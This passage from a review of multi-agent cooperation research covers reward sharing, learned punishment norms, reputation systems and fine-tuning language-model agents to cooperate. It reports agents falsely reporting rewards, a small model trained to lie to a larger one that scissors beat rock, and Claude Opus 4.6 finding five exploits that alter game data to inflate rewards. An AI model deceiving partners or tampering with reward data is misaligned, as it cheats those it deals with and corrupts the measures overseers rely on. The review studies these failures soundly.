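The right measure depends on what the points stand for. If they are money, the cleaner's wages should count as part of its earnings and be subtracted from the harvesters'. But suppose the apples are food that each agent brings home to a different household, and the payments are only numbers used in training. The cleaner's household would then go hungry however much the other agents "paid", so Kim and Sycara's comparison would be the right one. In either case, points from LIO's incentive functions or from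 a gifting budget are harder to count as sharing, because the payer doesn't give up anything it has earned.

### Bribes, false reports and enforcement

Agents can also pay each other to harm others. Suppose one agent in Harvest pays another 2 points to knock out a rival. If the payer then collects 5 more apples and the rival collects 6 fewer, the payer gains 3 points and the accomplice 2, but the group loses 1. The experiments above didn't test for such bribes. Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rules, the rival could veto such a contract, but private gifts between two agents don't need anyone else's consent.

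Agents may also lie to increase what others owe them. DRIVE relies on each agent to report its average reward truthfully. If two agents are cooperating and each earning 3, but one claims an average of −1, the other's reward falls from 3 to −1. If the points represented real money, the liar's reward would rise from 3 to 7. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can undermine cooperation. With many neighbours, a single liar can be enough to do this, because the lowest reply sets the penalty.

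Even an honest agreement needs enforcement. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the environment adjusts the rewards, so an agent cannot break a contract. Outside a simulation, a defector could refuse to pay. Sharing a proportion of rewards doesn't solve this, since an agent could hide part of what it earned.

Willis and colleagues describe several ways to make agents keep their commitments. Companies can sign legal contracts and enforce them in court, but only if the court can establish what happened. Smart contracts are programs, often on a blockchain, that make payments automatically when certain conditions are met. Agents could also hand their decisions to programs that inspect or simulate one another before the game starts, to check that each will do what was agreed.

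## Learning norms from approval and punishment

Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts worked because the researchers already knew which behaviour agents should pay for, such as removing waste from the river. Human groups often manage without a designer of this kind. People notice what others disapprove of, avoid doing it, and join in the disapproval when someone else does it. A shared pattern of approving some actions and punishing others is a norm, and agents can learn one by watching who punishes whom. (Groups can also reward good conduct, for instance with gifts, but most of the work on learned norms uses punishment.)

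### Predicting what the group will punish

Companies may refuse to share their agents' rewards or policies, but punishments can be public. For example, a driver can honk at someone who cuts in, even though the driver can't publish a reward signal. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from a public record of punishments.

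In their games, agents can zap each other with a beam. Whenever another agent is in range, zapping it counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these decisions, together with what the deciding agent could see. Learning then has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. Each agent trains a classifier, a separate neural network, on the public record. The classifier estimates how likely a member of the group would be to zap in a given situation.
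2. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when this estimate is at least 0.5, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it is lower. Holding fire brings neither.
3. The agent learns to maximise its reward from the game plus these bonuses and penalties.

The bonus trains agents to punish what others punish. They learn to obey the norm to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps.

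The designer never specifies which behaviour is bad. During early, mostly random play, agents may happen to zap harvesters slightly more often than cleaners. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus then encourages more zapping of harvesters, which strengthens the pattern. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

They tested the method in two games where agents have to both agree on what work to do and do it. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant patches in any colour. Each colour grows faster the more patches it occupies, so the group gets the most berries by settling on one colour. The second is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples don't grow if the agents clean both kinds equally. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and grey usually means it has been eating instead.

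Agents with classifiers earned more in both games than agents trained with the same algorithm alone, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment. In the berry game, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the patches on average. Agents in this game zapped each other about as often as before, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped.

In further tests in Cleanup, Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning past 50 million steps, when they normally stop. Returns rose early and then fell, possibly because once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group will punish it. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, but better than agents without classifiers.

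### A stable norm can favour one side

The agents in the berry game have different tastes. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. If an ordinary berry is worth 1 point, the possible norms give these rewards per berry:

| Colour the group settles on | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
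| Red | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 2 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 |

A group that has settled on planting red berries tends to punish agents for planting green, including those that would earn twice as much from green. The norm makes berries plentiful for everyone, but it keeps the unequal division in place.

Some groups settled on blue, which has a perfect equality score even though no agent prefers it. If the agents eat the same number of berries either way, switching to red would double the reward of half the group without reducing the other half's.

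Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or "deeply unfair" norms. The bonus for punishing depends on what the group already punishes, not on how the punishment affects anyone's returns. In Cleanup, a group could in principle learn to zap one particular agent whenever it left the river. That agent would do all the cleaning, and the classifiers would classify its attempts to eat as offences. Such a norm would have been hard to learn in these experiments because the agents' colours showed their recent work, not their identity.

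### Practising on a pointless rule

Agents also need skill to enforce a norm. In 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents acquire this skill when the researchers fix the rules in advance (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*). Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries worth 4 points each. There are enough berries for everyone, but one kind is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent gets only 1 point for each berry. By then it has usually eaten many others, so it can't easily learn which kind was poisonous.

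An agent that breaks a rule changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the change itself. Anyone can then earn points by zapping it, while zapping an innocent agent is expensive:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken a rule | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Has broken no rule | −20 | 35 | −55 |

Köster and colleagues compared groups with no rules, groups with a rule against the poisonous berry, and groups with both that rule and a rule against a harmless berry. They call the second rule a "silly rule" because obeying it doesn't directly benefit anyone. Groups with only the first rule earned more than groups with no rules, and groups with both rules earned the most.

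This happens because punishing offenders takes the same skills whichever berry they ate. An agent has to recognise the colour change, get close enough and aim. A second forbidden berry gives agents more offenders to practise on. Agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, and they can't learn this until others punish offenders reliably.

The group loses 20 points for each correct punishment, while a poisoned agent loses 3 points on each later berry. Punishing an agent for eating poison therefore benefits the group if it keeps agents from eating at least seven berries at the reduced value. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning directly, so it benefits the group only if the practice makes agents better at enforcing the useful rule against eating poison.

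*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, shows when the benefit appeared. Without rules, groups never learned to avoid the poison. Groups with the silly rule avoided it better than those with only the useful rule, but their total return was higher only in the middle of training. The difference in return remained statistically significant in the third and fourth of ten training periods after correction for multiple comparisons. Some groups with only the useful rule also relapsed into zapping innocent agents, while groups with both rules did not. A designer might therefore want to drop the silly rule once the agents have learned to punish accurately.

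The punisher earns 15 points whether or not the rule protects anyone, so agents would also learn to enforce a rule against eating the most nourishing berry, or a berry that only some of them like.

### Taking turns with a shared signal

The two halves of the group in the berry game could divide their rewards more fairly by alternating between planting red in one episode and green in the next. Both would then average 1.5 points per berry, but they would need some way of knowing whose turn it was.

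In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave agents a repeating sequence of numbers that all of them could see. The numbers had nothing to do with the task and worked like dates on a calendar. Up to 64 agents shared a simulated fishery, each choosing how much effort to put into fishing. Besides the numbers, each agent saw only its own past actions and rewards, not how many fish were left or what the others were doing.

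The amount caught for a given effort depends on the stock:

catch = effort × stock / (2 × natural stock)

The natural stock is the level where the fish population settles if nobody fishes. (The formula applies up to twice that level, as long as the catch doesn't exceed the fish available.) One unit of effort catches 0.5 units of fish at the natural level and 0.25 at half that level. Overfishing therefore makes later fishing less productive for everyone, even before the stock runs out.

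Suppose two agents each want to fish half the time. If they choose independently at random, both fish in a quarter of the steps and neither does in another quarter. If they can see a signal that alternates between 1 and 2, one can learn to fish on 1 and the other on 2, so exactly one fishes at each step. A third number could mark steps when neither fishes, to let the fish recover. The agents don't need to communicate, and the designer doesn't change their rewards.

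The signal raised the agents' total reward by 258% on average across the conditions tested, and by as much as 3,306%. The largest increase multiplied the reward by 34, which is possible only where groups without the signal were doing very badly. The signal also widened the range of conditions in which the fishery survived, by 46% on average.

Danassis and colleagues report that fairness remained high and contrast this with the unequal territories that Perolat and colleagues' agents created. But a signal doesn't guarantee equal turns. With ten numbers, one agent could fish on nine and the other on one, and they would avoid each other just as successfully. The signal also doesn't penalize fishing out of turn.

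Agents sometimes learn to take turns just by playing a game. Köster and colleagues mention a study in which agents took turns cleaning a river, as human players had done in the same game.

### Earning a reputation

Direct punishment requires agents to catch offenders, but reputation can work between agents that have never met. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation, so an agent that helps a stranger now may get help later from a different agent.

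Researchers usually study this with a one-sided version of the donation game described earlier, in which only the donor chooses whether to help, at a cost *c* to itself and a larger benefit *b* to the recipient. Observers then judge the donor, and in the simplest models everyone shares the same judgement. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, compare many possible rules for these judgements. The four best-known rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation:

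| What the donor did | Image scoring | Stern judging | Simple standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | bad | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Agents that use image scoring judge a donor only by what it did, while those that use stern judging also consider the recipient's reputation and approve of helping good agents and refusing to help bad ones.

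Suppose Carol has a bad reputation because she refused to help a good agent. Alice and Bob have good reputations, and both help only agents in good standing. Helping costs 1 point and gives the recipient 5. Bob first meets Carol, and then Alice meets Bob:

| | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Bob refuses to help Carol | Bob becomes bad | Bob stays good |
| Alice meets Bob | she refuses and becomes bad | she helps and stays good |
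| Points (Alice, Bob) | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |

Under image scoring, Bob loses his good reputation for refusing to help Carol, who had refused to help others, and Alice then loses hers for refusing to help Bob. Bob could have protected his reputation by helping Carol, but then Carol would have gained from her earlier refusal. Stern judging avoids this problem because Bob can refuse Carol and keep his good reputation. Carol can regain hers by helping an agent with a good reputation.

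### Reputation in a divided population

A reputation system can sustain a lot of cooperation and still exclude a minority. Smit and Santos divided a population into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10% that were identical apart from their group label. A norm could set different standards for behaviour within a group and between groups, and agents could consider both reputation and group when deciding whom to help. With 256 possible norms and 16 possible strategies for each group, there were 65,536 combinations. A combination was stable if no agent could do better by switching strategies while everyone else kept theirs.

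In some stable combinations, the majority helped only its own members and the minority never helped anyone. For example, if *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and agents meet at random, both agents belong to the majority in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of meetings, and the donor helps in all of these, ignoring errors. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a majority agent averages 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 3.6 points and a minority agent gets nothing. Smit and Santos measure fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's, so the fairness score is zero despite frequent cooperation.

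The majority also has more influence over whether cooperation survives. If the majority always refuses to help, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still cooperate if the minority refuses.

Norms that ignored group labels led to fair outcomes, though not always cooperative ones. Some norms that treated the groups differently also sustained high and fair cooperation, as long as the agents themselves ignored the labels. The best combinations used stern judging or simple standing within groups, and either of the two between groups. Image scoring within groups made cooperation collapse.

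Agents may not learn to behave this way even when the behavior is stable. Smit and Santos trained 50 agents, 45 in the majority and five in the minority, for 250,000 interactions in each of 50 runs. Agents treated help they received as a reward for their own most recent decision as a donor, which is a very indirect learning signal. Even with the benefit raised to ten times the cost, agents failed to reach the fair outcome consistently under several norms that had looked promising, though results worsened only slightly under stern judging and its close variants. When the benefit was smaller, success under stern judging depended on how many agents started with the right strategy.

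These scores compare the averages of two groups, so they would not reveal inequality within a group. The model also assumes that reputations are public and that the norm never changes.

### Which norms language models apply

People increasingly ask language models for advice about how to treat others, so a model's judgements could affect who gets help. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 prompts. Each prompt described a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient, and specified the model's prior judgement of the recipient. The model then had to judge the donor good or bad. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Llama, all since replaced by newer models.

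Except for Llama 2 7B, the models generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but varied in how they judged refusing them, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule.

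To estimate the long-term effects, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people who copied successful strategies and judged each other by a single norm. The benefit of helping was five times the cost. With public reputations, these were the levels of cooperation:

| Norm | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.24 |

Most of the models' norms would sustain cooperation levels between 0.5 and 0.75. Llama 3.3 70B's norm would come close to the maximum. GPT-4o's norm is close to simple standing but would sustain less cooperation than that similarity suggests, because the model sometimes approved of refusing to help good people.

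The ranking changed when people formed their own opinions of each other. Llama 3.3 70B's norm then produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which was close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. This may be because one disagreement can lead to another under stern judging. In the earlier example, suppose Bob thinks Carol is bad but Alice thinks she is good. If Bob refuses to help Carol, Alice will judge him bad, although he followed the norm as he understood it. Image scoring is less vulnerable to this because Alice doesn't need an opinion of Carol to judge what Bob did.

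Pires and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts and reported the effects on four models:

| Instruction | Effect on the model's norm |
|---|---|
| Try to maximise cooperation | all moved towards image scoring |
| Consider whether the judgement rewards helping and discourages refusing | all became less approving of refusal, though Llama 3.1 8B already approved of it very rarely |
| Imagine being the donor | Phi-4 moved towards simple standing, Qwen 2.5 7B towards image scoring, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning |
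| Imagine that everyone judged this way | Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B moved towards image scoring, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning |

Asking a model to maximise cooperation could therefore reduce cooperation. If reputations are public and the model starts near simple standing, moving towards image scoring gives it a norm that would sustain less cooperation. The same instruction could help if people form private opinions. When asked to imagine that everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B called the donor bad in every case, even when the donor helped a good person.

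Nearly all the models' judgements also varied unfairly with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, although the situation described made a bigger difference. Even small differences of this kind need attention, because Smit and Santos found that a norm that judges groups differently can exclude a minority from cooperation altogether. Pires and colleagues did not simulate groups, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

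### Norms that language models write themselves

Language models can also propose norms for their own group. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, AAMAS conference, May 2026) studied groups of agents that shared a lake. It used seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B.

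In each round, an agent decides how much effort to put into fishing and eats a fixed amount. It sees how some of the others did and can give up some of its own resources to punish one of them. Each agent then proposes a norm of about one sentence, the group votes, and the winning norm guides the next round. The agents don't get a formula linking their choices to their rewards, so they have to learn from what happens. Some start with a selfish belief, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and others with an altruistic one about preserving the lake.

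Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved. When fish grew back slowly, groups based on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer if they started out altruistic. Groups based on the smaller models collapsed early whatever they believed at first. When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit and outlasted the groups based on every other model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds. With the smaller models, altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

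Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models without the vote, without information about others' results, or without either. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with about 21 in the reference condition. Selfish groups with only the vote lasted 38 rounds on average. Seeing others' results may have hurt them by encouraging them to copy whoever had just caught the most. But GPT-4o groups lasted only about 17 rounds with the vote alone.

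Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in experiments with simpler agents that follow fixed rules, and those agents' fish stocks collapsed faster without it. The language-model experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of punishment. Every agent was also subject to the winning norm, whereas other experiments let language models choose whether to join a group that punishes.

The study measured how long groups survived and how efficiently they fished, but not how they divided the catch. A run ended when the first agent starved, so every agent needed enough fish to survive for the run to continue. As long as that condition was met, a group could vote for a norm that gave most of the fish to a few agents and still get a perfect score for survival.

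## Training language-model agents to cooperate

In the lake study, the models learned only from what was in their prompts. A developer can also fine-tune a model, changing its internal weights by rewarding it for good results. The rewards can be the same as in the experiments with small networks. But while a small network begins by acting at random and has to discover cooperation by accident, a pretrained language model has been trained on a lot of text about fairness and reciprocity, and it often cooperates before it has received any reward. Because it acts in words, it can also make promises and lie. It may have to deal with agents from other companies that behave unlike anything it met in training.

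### Ordinary training makes models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained four small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) to play two-player games against copies of themselves. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. The researchers called the actions A and B to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read about the game. Before training, every model scored more than constant defectors would, but after each had trained on its own reward, they all defected.

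Training an agent on its own reward accounts for the immediate gains from defecting but not the later losses, because it treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. A partner that is also learning will learn that cooperating doesn't increase its own reward and stop cooperating, which lowers the first agent's reward.

Training can also teach a small model to exploit a larger one. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to bargain with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 17 times its size, which did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would have entitled it to more, and GPT-OSS-120B believed it. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. Both opponents date from 2025 and used little reasoning in these tests, so current models may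 be harder to fool.

### How Advantage Alignment works

The remedy that Piche and colleagues adapted originated with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), the algorithm that Stastny and colleagues used in their bargaining tests. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA in 2018. A LOLA agent takes its partner's learning into account, so it can steer what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Small networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of them.

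Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed for small networks, is a form of opponent shaping that needs less computation. It assumes that a partner is more likely to choose actions from which it expects higher returns. An agent can therefore encourage behaviour that benefits it by raising the partner's return from that behaviour. To do this, the agent should be generous to its partner after rounds that went well for the agent, and harsh after rounds that went badly.

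In place of the agent's ordinary advantage in round *t* (how much better than expected its action turned out), Advantage Alignment uses

*A<sub>t</sub>* + β × γ × *B<sub>t</sub>* × Σ γ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A<sub>k</sub>*

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*.

- *A<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's own advantage in the current round.
- *B<sub>t</sub>* is the partner's advantage in the current round.
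- The sum measures how well the agent did in earlier rounds. Recent rounds count for more, because the discount factor γ is below 1.
- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the formula is the same as ordinary training.

Suppose that cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on how the first round went:

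| Agent's advantage in the first round | Added term | Total for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43 | 1.43 |
| −2 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × −2) = −2.43 | −3.43 |

This training makes the agent more likely to cooperate after a good first round, even though cooperating lowers its own payoff. If the first round went badly, it discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would. The agent sees the earlier moves in its prompt, so it can learn both responses, which together resemble tit-for-tat.

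This formula differs from a fixed altruism weight on the partner's reward because the partner's advantage can count for or against an action. It also doesn't compare the two players' returns, so it contains no preference for fairness. The added term doesn't depend on why a round went well, so an agent that did well by exploiting its partner is still encouraged to be generous afterwards, which could teach the partner to tolerate exploitation.

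Multiplying advantages causes another problem because the product of two negative numbers is positive. After rounds that went badly for the agent, training can therefore reinforce actions that hurt its partner. With a high β, agents can also increase the added term by doing badly themselves. Piche and colleagues used the smallest β that reliably moved agents away from greedy play in each game.

### Estimating advantages in long conversations

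Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of the expected return. A second network can provide one, but such estimates have often been unreliable for language models. Another common method is to sample many continuations from the same point, but this takes too much compute when a conversation has many turns.

Piche and colleagues instead ran groups of complete games with the same random events, such as the same deal of hands. For each game, they compared an agent's return from a given round onwards with a group-relative baseline, the average return in the group's other games. If an agent earns 50, 20, 30 and 40 points in four games, its advantage in the first is 50 − (20 + 30 + 40)/3 = 20. Using the same random events removes the luck of the deal from the comparison. The comparison is less exact in later rounds, because the players may have behaved differently by then.

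Another change was to have the agent play half of its training games against an earlier version of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest habits.

### Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues designed a game called Trust-and-Split to test whether agents can use language to cooperate. In each of ten rounds, two players divide 10 coins. Each player has a different private hand: rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1. They each send one message, then request coins at the same time. If they request more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. It then reveals the hands and requests, so a player finds out about a lie before the next round.

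| Requests | Points for the winning hand | Points for the losing hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask for all 10 coins | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Only the winning hand asks for coins | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Dividing the coins equally gives the same result as mutual greed. Dividing the points equally would give about nine coins to the player who values them less and leave each player with only about nine points. Both do best on average if the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, since each can expect to have that hand half the time. This is also fair in the long run, but the player with the losing hand has to trust its partner to give up the coins when their positions are reversed.

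Agents trained on their own reward learned to tell the truth about their hands and then ask for all the coins anyway.

In a simpler game, Split No-Comm, the players can't send messages. They divide hats, books and balls, and both can see what each item is worth to the other. The items are worth the same in total to each player, so if every item goes to whoever values it more, with ties divided equally, both earn the same.

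### Results with greedy and cooperative partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment eight times on each game. They then paired the trained agents with greedy agents and with cooperators that did not retaliate. In Split No-Comm, these partners followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were models trained on their own reward or on the joint total. The table gives average points per round, in the order of the names. (The 127.5 for two cooperators follows from the rules of the game.)

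| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator, cooperator | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, same | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Agents trained to maximize their combined reward earned the most with each other, but greedy agents exploited them heavily. The Advantage Alignment agents earned less with each other but lost very little to greedy partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated, and lost only the first round to a defector. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked in that game, but not reliably in the other two.

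A harder test is to let a new model learn to exploit the agent. When Piche and colleagues trained a selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, the learner cooperated because cooperating earned it the most. The same kind of learner had exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

Each part of the method mattered in at least one game. The next table shows the average points agents scored when they played each other, over three training runs.

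| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group-relative baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The evidence that the method trains fairness is weak. In these games, two greedy agents earn as much as each other on average, and so do two cooperators, so moving from greed to cooperation raises the total without making the division more even. The trained agents also took more than half when they met cooperators that didn't retaliate.

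Some of that exploitation may come from failed training runs. In each bargaining game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two agents treated cooperators as the fully greedy agents did, they would account for the whole gap in Trust-and-Split and more than half of it in Split No-Comm. The rest of that gap would suggest that the successful agents also exploited cooperators somewhat.

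Reliability is also a problem. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, Olmo 3 7B, without adjusting the settings, all three runs failed and the model produced malformed text. Like several earlier methods, the method needs both players' rewards during training, though the finished agent doesn't.

### A moral rule or a joint total

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, put moral standards directly into the reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from 2024, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One reward was a rule that penalized the model 3 points for defecting against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. Another was the sum of both players' points. The table shows what each reward gives for cooperating and defecting if the partner makes the same move every round.

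| Reward | Partner cooperates (cooperate / defect) | Partner defects (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Rule | 0 / −3 | 0 / 0 |
| Joint total | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Own points plus rule | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The joint total favours cooperating even with a player that always defects, which gets 4 points while the model gets none. The rule forbids defecting against a cooperator but allows defecting against a defector. When combined with the model's own points, the rule favours cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

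The main training partner played tit-for-tat. Models trained on their own points learned to defect, although always cooperating with this partner would have earned them 3 points a round, while always defecting earned 1 point a round after the first. Models trained on the joint total learned to cooperate. Those trained on the rule almost never broke it, and generally cooperated even when it allowed them to defect. Those trained on the combined reward cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against cooperators.

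Fine-tuning could also undo selfishness to some extent. Tennant and colleagues rewarded some models for scoring points for themselves for 500 episodes, then gave them a moral reward for another 500. These models didn't become as cooperative during training as models given only the moral reward, but they behaved similarly in later tests.

The researchers then tested the models on four other games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, the concert game, and a game where the highest total requires defecting. Models trained on the rule almost always kept to it, and they mostly defected after their partner defected. Models trained on the joint total cooperated whatever the game or the partner's last move, which worked particularly badly in the game where defecting was best for both players. These models had apparently learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without learning to work out which action raised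 the total.

Some of this transfer may be a habit of choosing certain labels. In training, "action1" meant cooperating and "action2" defecting. The new games used "action3" and "action4" in the same order, so always choosing the lower number would also look like cooperation. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the models failed to adjust. Following the rule is harder to explain as a label habit, because a model that doesn't always cooperate must attend to its partner's last move to follow it.

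Neither reward measures how evenly the players share their points, though the rule does prevent one kind of unfair treatment. The rule is also easier to apply than the joint total, because the trainer needs to see only the partner's last move, not its rewards.

### Lessons that made cooperation worse

A model can also learn from experience not to cooperate, even if its weights don't change. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, October 2025) tested a curriculum, meaning a series of games meant to prepare agents for a harder one. The players were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from it, and the researchers added these to the players' prompts. In the final game, four players contributed to a shared fund for ten rounds and could pay to punish each other.

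| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A short version of the fund game | 199.0 |
| Three games in random order | 182.0 |
| The same three games, starting with two Prisoner's Dilemmas | 153.6 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4%. It started with very short games in which defecting was the rational choice, and the agents applied that lesson to a longer game where cooperation could raise their payoffs. One DeepSeek agent defected from the first round, calling this "the dominant strategy to avoid being the sole cooperator". Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism. They acknowledge that a curriculum starting with games that reward cooperation might have worked better.

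They also tested communication in a four-player Stag Hunt. Letting each player send a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in groups of four different models. In groups with two pairs of related models, cooperation stayed at about 50%, but average payoffs rose from 17.9 to 30 and stopped varying. The researchers tested communication and the curriculum in different games, so these results don't show that communication is better in general. Stag Hunt is also the easier game for communication, because players defect in it only out of fear that others will defect. For both experiments, the researchers report cooperation rates and average payoffs, which provide little evidence about fairness.

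### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program to play the game instead of choosing each move itself. In March 2026, Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote a program that controlled all ten agents in Cleanup or Gathering, then revised it three times after seeing the results. In one condition, the model saw only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Both conditions instructed the model to maximise reward per agent.

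| Game and model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, all scores | Equality, reward only | Equality, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

(The equality score can be negative here because some agents' returns were negative.)

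The efficiency score is the average reward in different units, so it can't explain the improvement, but the other scores help the model work out what went wrong. In Cleanup, too few cleaners can produce the same average reward as too many. Sustainability is low when there are too few, because apples run out, and equality is low when there are too many, because in this version agents lose points for cleaning while the harvesters benefit. Gallego found that a program written with all the scores assigned more cleaners as pollution rose, while one written with only the reward never let more than four of the ten agents clean.

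Equality improved even though nobody had told the models to aim for it, but Gemini's score of 0.54 in Cleanup is still far from an even division. Each condition had only three runs, and the efficiency results overlapped. Gemini's efficiency ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with the reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with all the scores.

Gallego saw no cheating in these runs. In a separate test, he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. All five worked because a program could alter the game's data as well as read it. The most effective raised the cheating agent's reward to 59 times its normal level. Some changed the environment in ways that benefited everyone, and one produced higher efficiency than any of the honest programs. High scores on social measures are therefore not enough to show that agents have cooperated.

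### Choosing the total or the worst-off agent

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, May 2026) compared optimizing for efficiency, measured by the group's total return, with optimizing for fairness, measured by the return of the worst-off agent. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as a researcher, rewriting the instructions, feedback and tools that another model used to write programs for the agents. It kept the changes that improved the chosen objective. The table gives the average of two runs for each combination in Cleanup.

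| Program writer and objective | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
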